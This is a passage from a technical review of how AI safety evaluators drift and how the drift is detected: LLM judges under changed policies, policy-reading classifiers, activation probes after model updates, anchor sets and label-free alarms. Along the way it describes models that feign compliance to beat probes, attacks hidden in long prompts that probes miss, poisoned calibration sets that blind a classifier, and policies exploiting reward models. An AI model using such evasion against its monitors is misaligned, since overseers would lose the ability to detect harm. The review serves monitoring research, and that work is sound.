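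Other training methods produce other kinds of answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against classifiers that read their activations. When the researchers kept updating the classifiers, the selected models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses. Many other responses changed the subject to something harmless, appeared to comply but gave no usable instructions, or broke down into disrupted text. A judge that searches for refusals would count nearly all of these as compliance.

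### Judges given a new definition of harm

When the definition of harm changes, the obvious response is to write the new definition into the judge's prompt. Alloula and colleagues tested whether this works by giving 13 judges the same texts under a standard definition of safety and two altered ones. One altered definition classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm.

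On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Removing the definition from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy measured against the standard definition. The judges had evidently been applying a notion of safety from their training that happened to match the standard definition. High agreement with human labels under a familiar policy is therefore no evidence that a judge has used the policy in its prompt.

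Two further tests suggest that the judges have difficulty with safety in particular, not with following instructions. In one, the definition made only ball sports unsafe, and most judges labelled every text correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which mislabelled 15% to 45% of the texts that are normally harmful but that the sports rule allowed. In the other test, Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. A developer could easily try this rewording.

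The judges were better at using new facts than at applying a changed rule. On 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. A judge can therefore keep up with some changes in language through its prompt alone.

The altered definitions were deliberately strange, so a judge that does not apply them might still apply a modest revision such as OpenAI's. Alloula and colleagues cite a study by Weng and colleagues in which some of the four judges adapted when the definition changed from strict to lenient. But a modest revision also affects fewer verdicts, so a developer is less likely to notice if the judge fails to apply it.

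### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some newer classifiers are trained to follow whatever policy they are given. The best known is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, it takes the developer's policy as input each time it labels a text and reasons about how the policy applies. Developers can therefore change a rule by editing the policy instead of collecting new labels.

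OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to label a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The special training helped, but the classifier still made at least one mistake on more than half the texts.

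*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, and the classifier has to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, usually about six. The table shows how often it got the whole set right.

| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
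| About 16 independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| About 33 rules in invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

An exact match is a demanding standard, because a classifier that judged each of 16 rules correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 44% of the time. The 38.6% result on the simplest policies is therefore compatible with good judgment of individual rules. The collapse on the second kind of policy is more serious. Most of it disappeared when the classifier judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for it. The classifier could apply most of the rules but could not work out how they fitted together. Judging rules separately takes far more computation, since a policy with 29 rules needs 29 verdicts on every conversation.

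The invented terms probably make the third kind of policy harder than a normal update, which mostly uses familiar words. They also avoid the conflict between a new rule and previously learned behaviour that caused problems for the judges in Alloula and colleagues' study. *SingGuard* (2026) tests that conflict directly by including texts whose correct label under the supplied policy is the opposite of the usual one. The table compares a general model with SingGuard-slow, the version of the paper's classifier that did best on average.

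| Correct label under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard-slow |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, as usual | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe, but usually safe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe, as usual | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Safe, but usually unsafe | 73.8% | 72.2% |

Accuracy was lowest on newly forbidden texts, so a developer who tightens a policy can expect the classifier to miss much of what it newly forbids. SingGuard-slow caught more of these texts than the general model, but it also caught more of the texts that are unsafe under any policy. When the policy reversed the usual label, SingGuard-slow's accuracy was about 19 points lower on both safe and unsafe texts, while the general model's was 14 points lower on safe texts and 21 points lower on unsafe ones. The training seems to have made the classifier better at spotting violations but not much better at following a changed rule, though the texts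 in each group may also differ in difficulty.

Developers can build a similar test for their own policies. *LPG* (2026) took examples that broke a policy, deleted every rule they broke, and changed the correct label to "safe". A classifier that recognises harmful text but ignores the policy will get these examples wrong.

No written policy solves strategic dishonesty, because a classifier needs to know some chemistry or computing to tell whether instructions would work. Reading a policy is also slow and expensive, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reads a policy. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal version of the policy reader checks. If those classifiers learned the old rule, they may never pass newly forbidden content to the model that reads the new rule.

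## Classifiers that read a model's internal activations

Panfilov and colleagues used activation classifiers to detect fake instructions that misled judges reading only the text. A model's activations can contain information missing from its text, but they also change whenever a developer updates the model.

### How a linear activation classifier works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, known as an activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. To build a classifier, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the vectors from one layer, and fits a weight for each number. The score for a new prompt is

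s = w · x + b

where x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, and the classifier flags the prompt if s reaches a chosen threshold. The developer can use the last token's vector for x or average over several tokens.

The score depends only on how far x lies along the direction of w. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with w = (2, 0), b = −1 and a threshold of 0. A prompt with x = (1, 3) scores 1, and the classifier flags it. If an update moves x to (1, −5), the score is still 1. If the update instead moves x to (0.2, 3), a much smaller change, the score falls to −0.6 and the classifier no longer flags the prompt.

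An update may change a model's activations but leave its text almost the same, because the later layers change too. A text classifier's verdicts would then hardly change, but a frozen activation classifier could be reading the wrong direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction associated with refusal changes during post-training, and that the base model's direction is of limited use for steering the later model. If the new model's activation vectors have a different number of dimensions, the old classifier can't run.

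### Why developers use them

Activation classifiers add little computation because they read activations the generator has already produced. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen classifier had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. When the judge decided the 8% of cases where the classifier was least certain, the combined error rate was lower than either achieved alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings in deploying activation classifiers in Gemini.

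*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for Reflection AI's model Beam. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a judge that read the text. Running it on an extra chip slowed the model's output by 0.6%. Its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, which probably accounts for some of its lead over the judge.

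### A collapse under simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that these classifiers can fail after tiny changes to the activations. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from the last-token activations of two Qwen models, scaling every activation vector to length 1. They then froze the classifier, altered the vectors of the test comments to imitate a model update, and rescaled them to length 1.

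At a drift setting of σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. Confidence stayed high because noise can reverse the sign of a score without reducing its magnitude. With a threshold of 0, for example, scores of 2 and −2 give opposite verdicts, each with 88% confidence.

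Sahoo and colleagues did not test a real update, and they warn that real updates may behave differently. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments about 20% harder to separate from harmless ones. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion, so the difference in size could be the cause.

### How large the simulated drift was

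The paper's abstract equates σ = 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°. Whether that is right depends on which of the paper's three kinds of drift produced the result:

- Directional drift adds σv to every vector, where v is a fixed vector of length 1. The shift has length 0.02, so the rotation is at most about 1.1°.
- Rotational drift turns the vectors by σ × 90°, or 1.8°.
- Gaussian drift adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. Random noise is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the rotation is about arctan 0.60, or 31°.

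The paper explains the collapse at σ = 0.02 by calculating the effect of Gaussian noise in 896 dimensions. The main result therefore most likely describes a rotation of about 31°, not 1°. The noise is also 60% of the size of a typical coordinate, which is about 0.033 in a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates.

Even so, the paper's calculation does not explain a fall in accuracy to chance. It uses a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would reverse the sign of that score only about 5% of the time. A more likely cause is that the classifier divides each coordinate by its usual spread, which magnifies noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

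Sahoo and colleagues report that the other two kinds of drift also brought AUROC close to 50% at their largest settings. The result for directional drift is hard to explain, because adding the same vector to every activation changes all the scores by nearly the same amount. This should barely change the ranking of the scores, which determines AUROC.

### What happened after real updates

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of four base models and tested them on real successors of those models. The classifiers learned to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests also contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each classifier, unchanged, to two models built from the same base: the developer's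 chat model and a reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the classifier's weights, where it has no effect.

A large rotation is not enough to break a classifier. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rotated the activations of individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38° on average, a range that includes the 31° in the noise experiment. The noise did more damage, probably because it moved each comment's activations in a separate random direction. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so the activations of similar prompts tend to move together.

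*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage. The study trained linear classifiers for four tasks on two models and tested them after 12 kinds of update, running 2,520 tests across different layers and training samples. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

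| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | 0.8–3.3% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How often accuracy fell also depended on the task. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for classifiers that detect private information and 36% for those that detect harmful prompts, but in only 8% for those trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's classifiers were also trained on XSTest, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. However, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found clear losses on XSTest after fine-tuning for refusal, but no comparable loss from quantization alone.

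When Duan retrained the classifiers on the updated models' activations, the classifiers recovered most of the lost accuracy, because the activations still encoded the information, but in a different direction.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

An update can also make a classifier unusable while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then tested the frozen classifiers on 16 public model updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

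An update to the model can cause more false alarms if it raises every score by a similar amount. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their average, so that 1% exceed it. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. Lower scores would reduce false alarms but let more harmful prompts through.

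Tsatsos's classifiers had a similar problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in a second test set when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the reasoning models.

The repair is simple if the developer has kept a set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran their stored prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold, which brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. This method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts that the classifier scored highly, the new threshold was so high that the classifier caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

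If a classifier becomes worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, choosing a new threshold cannot fix that. For Duan's harmful-prompt classifiers, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold would not recover this loss, because the measure already allows for a new threshold.

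### What refitting costs

Refitting a classifier that judges prompts usually takes little work. The correct label for a prompt does not depend on which model processes it, so a developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and refit the classifier's weights. Tsatsos used 450 prompts, and Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples.

Kramár and colleagues tested changes in the prompts given to one version of Gemini, not transfer between versions. A linear classifier that averaged over all the tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes these attacks, since a 100-token request makes up 1/9,000 of the average in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on long prompts solved much of the problem for a more complex classifier but cost 22 times as much. Another classifier, which looked for high scores within short stretches of text,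 missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts without that training.

Alfano and colleagues trained their classifier on more than a million labelled passages. They ran recorded conversations, including some written by other models, through Beam to get the activations. The same recordings could therefore train a classifier for Beam's successor, but the developer would have to run all of them through the new model.

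A developer who no longer has the labelled prompts can try to translate the old classifier to work on the new model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and used the paired activations to find a rotation between the models' activation spaces. They then applied the rotation to classifiers trained on the first model. On the main prompt-classification tasks, the translated classifiers kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of classifiers trained directly on the second model, even when the models came from different families.

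Training an equally good classifier from scratch required only 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend refitting whenever the labelled texts are available.

Duan used a similar translation between versions of the same model and repaired all 111 damaged classifiers selected for the test. But the standard was low, since a classifier counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. Shire and Kim found that translation often left the false alarm rate far from its target, so a translated classifier still needs a new threshold.

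Translation worked much less well when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. One of Alpman and Altun's classifiers predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the model it was trained on and 0.62 after translation. The models often changed their answers on different prompts, so some of the old labels were wrong for the new model. A developer who wants to detect lying or strategic dishonesty faces the same problem and may have to collect and label new answers from each model version.

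It is hard to label correctly whether a model has lied. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and found that about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 checked them. They also fine-tuned models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC was 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. These detectors were not activation classifiers, and the study did not test them across model versions. But if activation classifiers have the same weakness, refitting one on old kinds of lie will not prepare it for a new model that lies in a different way.

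## Detecting that an evaluator has drifted

An evaluator that has lost accuracy may still produce scores that look normal. A developer can detect the loss by collecting new human labels, re-scoring old outputs that already have labels, or watching for warning signs that need no labels. The methods that take less work detect fewer kinds of drift.

### Labelling new outputs

The most direct test is to draw a random sample of the current generator's outputs, have people label them, and compare the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity with the values from its original validation. A difference too large to be due to chance indicates that the evaluator has drifted. This test can detect a loss of accuracy from any cause if the labels are correct.

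It needs a lot of labels. Suppose sensitivity was 0.90 at validation and the developer wants to notice a fall to 0.80. With n harmful outputs in each period, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n) = √(0.25 / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.10 gives

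n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196

The developer therefore needs about 196 harmful outputs per period. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the developer would have to label about 19,600 randomly sampled outputs to find that many. At the rate OpenAI estimated for harassment, 8.6 in every 100,000 turns, the developer would have to label about 2.3 million.

If the original validation set was so large that the figure of 0.90 is practically exact, about 85 harmful outputs are enough. More are needed if the outputs answer similar prompts, because an evaluator tends to get similar outputs right or wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured changes in models' behaviour with several paraphrases of each question. Similarity among the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. An effect that large would raise a requirement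 of 196 outputs to nearly 600.

Specificity is much easier to check than sensitivity. A sample of 19,600 outputs contains about 19,400 harmless ones, enough to detect a change of 0.6 percentage points from a specificity of 95%. Developers are therefore likely to notice extra false alarms long before they notice extra misses.

### Why labelling only the flagged outputs is not enough

Labelling only flagged outputs measures precision but not how many harmful outputs the evaluator misses, even though flagged outputs contain far more harm than a random sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the evaluator flagged 125, of which 80 were harmful, and missed another 20 harmful outputs. If a new generator causes it to miss 80 instead of 20, sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, but the flagged outputs can look exactly as they did before.

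Stratified sampling is a better way to save labels. The developer divides the outputs into groups by score, labels a different share of each group, and weights the results by the size of the group. In this invented example, the developer has 100,000 outputs and can afford 3,000 labels:

| Evaluator's score | Outputs | Harmful outputs | Outputs labelled | Harmful outputs found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
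| High (flagged) | 1,500 | 800 | 500 | 267 |
| Just below the threshold | 3,500 | 150 | 1,000 | 43 |
| Low | 95,000 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.8 |

A random sample of 3,000 outputs would contain about 30 harmful ones, and the evaluator would have missed only six of those. The stratified sample contains about 44 misses, and the standard error of the estimated sensitivity falls from about 7 percentage points to 5.

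Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where each harmful output the labellers find represents about 63. The estimated sensitivity is about 84% if they find none, which happens 45% of the time, and about 74% if they find two. Stratified sampling therefore helps most when the evaluator nearly flagged the harmful outputs it missed, and least when a new generator's harmful outputs get very low scores. The developer still has to label many low-scoring outputs to find out whether harmful outputs are scoring that low.

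### Agreement beyond chance

Developers often summarise a comparison with human labels as the percentage of verdicts that match. Some matches would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the evaluator and the people labelled outputs independently, each at their usual rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, people labelled 10% harmful, the evaluator flagged 12.5%, and 93.5% of the labels matched. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 0.80, so κ is 0.135 / 0.20, or about 0.68.

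Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with κ for 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons between pairs of answers with expert verdicts, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than κ for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest κ, 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%. On two other benchmarks, the gap averaged about 24 and 10 points.

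Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and κ to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since a verdict can be "first answer", "second answer" or "tie". With chance agreement at one third, raw agreement of 85% would give a κ of about 0.78. Their raw figure also excludes all comparisons the experts called ties. If κ includes them, mistakes on ties lower κ without affecting raw agreement, which would account for much of the gap.

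κ is a poor drift alarm because it depends on how common harm is. If harm in the earlier example fell from 10% of outputs to 1%, with sensitivity still 80% and specificity still 95%, κ would fall from 0.68 to 0.22. The evaluator would be exactly as good at recognising each kind of output as before. Sensitivity and specificity do not have this problem, so they are better for comparing periods.

A consistent evaluator can still be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also favoured one position over the other about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. They advise developers to check repeatability and position bias together, and to use at least two different benchmarks. A judge's ranking can differ widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the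 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

### Re-scoring an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with trusted labels. People label the outputs once, and the developer periodically has the evaluator score them again. This is useful when another company hosts the evaluator and may update it without notice.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a monitor that re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new outputs. It compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score with the average gap at the start. The monitor keeps a running total that begins at 1, and multiplies it by a number above 1 when the gap has moved in a suspected direction and below 1 when it has moved the other way. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li kept ten totals, one for each direction of five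 quality ratings, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitor runs.

An ordinary significance test repeated after every observation gives no such guarantee. On the same anchors, repeated testing at the 5% level raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li then tested a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average ratings by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs when it used 200 anchors and one was re-scored after every five outputs, but in only four runs when it used 50 anchors and one was re-scored after every 20 outputs. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the 200-anchor setup detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

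An anchor set cannot show that the model being judged has changed, because the anchors are old outputs. A frozen evaluator will keep giving them the same scores, apart from random variation, even if it judges the newest model badly. For example, if the anchors are ordinary answers, a classifier that misses harm in stories or reasoning traces will keep passing this test.

Li's monitor has the same gap. It also tracks scores on new outputs, and it attributes each alarm to either the judge or the system being scored. It has no category for a judge that has stayed the same but become less accurate because the system now writes differently. Such a judge could make the system look worse than it is, or trigger no alarm. To check for this, the developer has to add newly labelled outputs from the current system.

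### Anchors when a judge is replaced

When a developer deliberately replaces a judge, anchors can also help show what kind of change has occurred. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. They propose a check of about 200 judge calls on 48 anchors, some sound and some flawed, which looks for three problems in this order:

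| Problem | Sign on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The judge no longer separates good from bad | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors score almost the same | Do not use the new judge |
| The order has changed | The two versions rank the anchors less alike than two runs of either version do | Re-score the old outputs or keep the old judge |
| All scores have moved up or down | More than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions change | Recalibrate the scores |

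The worst change came with a minor update, Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave the same score to 93% of a wider set of 300 proposals. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so a developer who read only the comments would have seen nothing wrong. The problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code, so the anchors need to resemble the material the judge will score.

Even then, anchors may give the wrong size for a change. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, where the difference could have been chance. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the change. The new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set, and the share of decisions that changed was 12.5% on the anchors and 33% on the wider set. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing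 most of the data. They tested the finished rule on only two later replacements, and it gave the same advice both times, to recalibrate. The table is a reasonable starting point, but there is little evidence for its exact cut-offs.

### Alarms that need no labels

People cannot label outputs as fast as a deployed system produces them, so developers also look for signs of drift in unlabelled data. The table lists the main signs.

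| Signal | What it needs | Alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | A record of earlier scores | Recent scores differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount | New harm that scores like harmless text |
| Disagreement | A second evaluator | The evaluators disagree more often than before | Mistakes they share |
| Unfamiliar input | Numerical representations of earlier texts | New texts lie far from the earlier ones | A changed label for a familiar text |
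| Confidence | The evaluator's stated probabilities | Average confidence falls | Confident mistakes |

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for changes in the distribution of a safety classifier's scores, using four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Each test was a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For each score, it calculated the share of each group at or below that score, and it raised an alarm when the largest difference between the two shares passed a threshold. In 694 of 800 tests (86.8%), it detected the change without raising a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. When it compared 100 scores at a time, it took about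 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

These results do not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The new texts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. In one condition, a length limit cut the harmful passage out of two-thirds of the new texts and left only harmless padding, but the monitor still raised alarms within 50 prompts on average. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic, though Leong tested this on only one classifier.

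An evaluator can also become much less accurate without a visible change in its scores. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and a classifier catches 90% of them. If half of a new generator's harmful outputs score like harmless ones, sensitivity falls to about 45%. But only 0.5% of the scores change, so the difference the monitor measures rises by at most 0.005, while two groups of 100 scores from the same distribution typically differ by about 0.12 by chance.

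Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to detect errors more directly by training probes on Llama Guard 3's activations to estimate the chance that each verdict was wrong. They used one probe for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe". Training the probes takes labelled examples, but the monitor then runs without labels. It raises an alarm when verdicts that are probably wrong become persistently more common than they were on normal traffic. Tracking the two verdicts separately matters because the share of outputs a classifier blocks, the easiest thing to monitor, does not change when new harm gets past it.

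They tested the monitor by gradually adding a kind of harm absent from the probes' training data. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically once the new material reached 11.5% of traffic, by which point roughly 400 texts of the new kind had arrived. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without drift. As an alarm, the probes offered little advantage over a simple score-distribution test, which also caught all 100 cases, slightly later (at 13.4%) but with no false alarms.

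The new material could grow to 30% of traffic, which made the drift easier for both methods to detect than a rare change would be. The drift also came from new subjects of harm, not from a new generator. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several kinds of harm one after another and updated the monitor's baseline for normal traffic each time, two of the five sequences ended with a new kind that raised no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels a sample to check whether the classifier is missing the new harm.

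Neither study tested reward models. A score-distribution alarm would be hard to interpret on a reward model while a policy is being trained against it, because the scores are supposed to rise. The alarm would go off whether the answers had improved or the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

Disagreement between evaluators gives firmer evidence because it sets a minimum error rate. If two evaluators give different safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 10% of outputs, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 5% or more. Evaluators that agree can still have high error rates, because they can make the same mistakes, as the judges in the *Coin Flip* audit did.

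Measures of unfamiliar input have a different weakness, because almost any new text can look unfamiliar. For three of the four classifiers in Leong's study, a simple model could perfectly separate the old texts from the new ones using their numerical representations. This shows that the texts differ, but not whether the classifiers are less accurate on the new ones.

These measures give no signal if the correct labels change while the texts stay the same. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that decline to answer when they are unsure, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a small shift of this kind within 2,000 checks. The risk is greater when a phrase changes meaning among users than when a developer rewrites a content policy, because the developer knows that the labels have changed, but nobody announces the new meaning.

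An evaluator's confidence doesn't reveal its errors when it is confidently wrong, as the activation classifiers in Sahoo and colleagues' drift simulation often were. Sandoval and Topcu found that ordinary safety classifiers also often gave confident "safe" verdicts to the harmful texts they missed. When the researchers looked for these misses using only the classifier's final score, they found 9 to 49 percentage points fewer than when they used its activations.

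Some repairs also work without labels, but they can hide remaining errors. For example, the new thresholds that Shire and Kim set for activation classifiers restore the false alarm rate but don't show how much harm the classifiers miss.

Label-free alarms are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect labels. Sandoval and Topcu start an audit of 300 labelled texts after each alarm. A developer who relied on alarms alone would never check the cases in which the alarm failed to go off, so some labelling has to happen on a fixed schedule.

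### A change that two scorers could not detect

Even an accurate evaluator can miss a change in the generator if the developer tests the generator in the wrong setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice in which 75% of the answers were subtly harmful, and trained a comparison model on correct answers to the same questions. Both models answered 180 prompts about whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. An LLM classifier labelled each answer, and an LLM judge separately rated it from 1 to 7.

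| Reasoning | Change in aligned answers (classifier) | Change in average rating (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| On | −1.2 points | −0.02 |
| Off | −30.4 points | −1.74 |

Neither scorer detected a change when the model's reasoning was on, but the same weights produced a large change when it was off. The model's activations, measured with reasoning off, had also moved most of the way towards those of a model trained only on harmful advice.

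The scorers had not made a mistake, because with reasoning on, the answers had hardly changed. Human labellers would probably have found nothing either. The judge's scale was also poorly suited to showing small differences, since 97% of the comparison model's answers already had the top rating. A developer who checks an evaluator on new outputs should therefore draw them from every setting in which the generator will run, including with reasoning shortened or switched off.

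Kaplan also found that two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 points, as did results for the same model on different servers, so a developer should not treat a change of that size as drift. Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes far more data, with about 4,000 independent answers from each model needed to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Most of the variation came from the models' own randomness and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better classifier would.

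Kaplan argues that a judge can detect changes in a model more capable than itself, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. As evidence, he notes that two sets of answers from one model show no average difference, whatever the judge's errors. But those two sets contain the same mix of answers by design. A new model may give more of the answers that the judge handles badly, such as partial answers, and the biases then no longer cancel. The score can then show a false change in the rate of harm or miss a real one. To check whether the rate has changed, the developer needs human labels for outputs from both the old and new models.

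## How evaluators are retrained, and how often

When an evaluator loses accuracy, developers usually retrain it on newer outputs with new labels. Some retrain on a fixed schedule without waiting for evidence of a loss. The two most detailed public accounts of such a schedule, from Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023, both concern reward models.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters. People talked to the models and chose between two answers at each turn, and a reward model learned from their choices.

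One experiment shows why the researchers did not rely on a single reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one of them and scored its answers with both. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. The test cannot detect errors that both reward models share, so the scores may have begun to overstate the quality of the answers earlier.

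Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. Their remedy was a cycle that they repeated roughly every week for about five weeks:

1. Train the best policy possible and let people talk to it.
2. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.
3. Train a new reward model on all of them, and a new policy against that reward model.

The table shows the final reward model's accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

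| Source of the answers | Comparisons collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86,000 | 74% |
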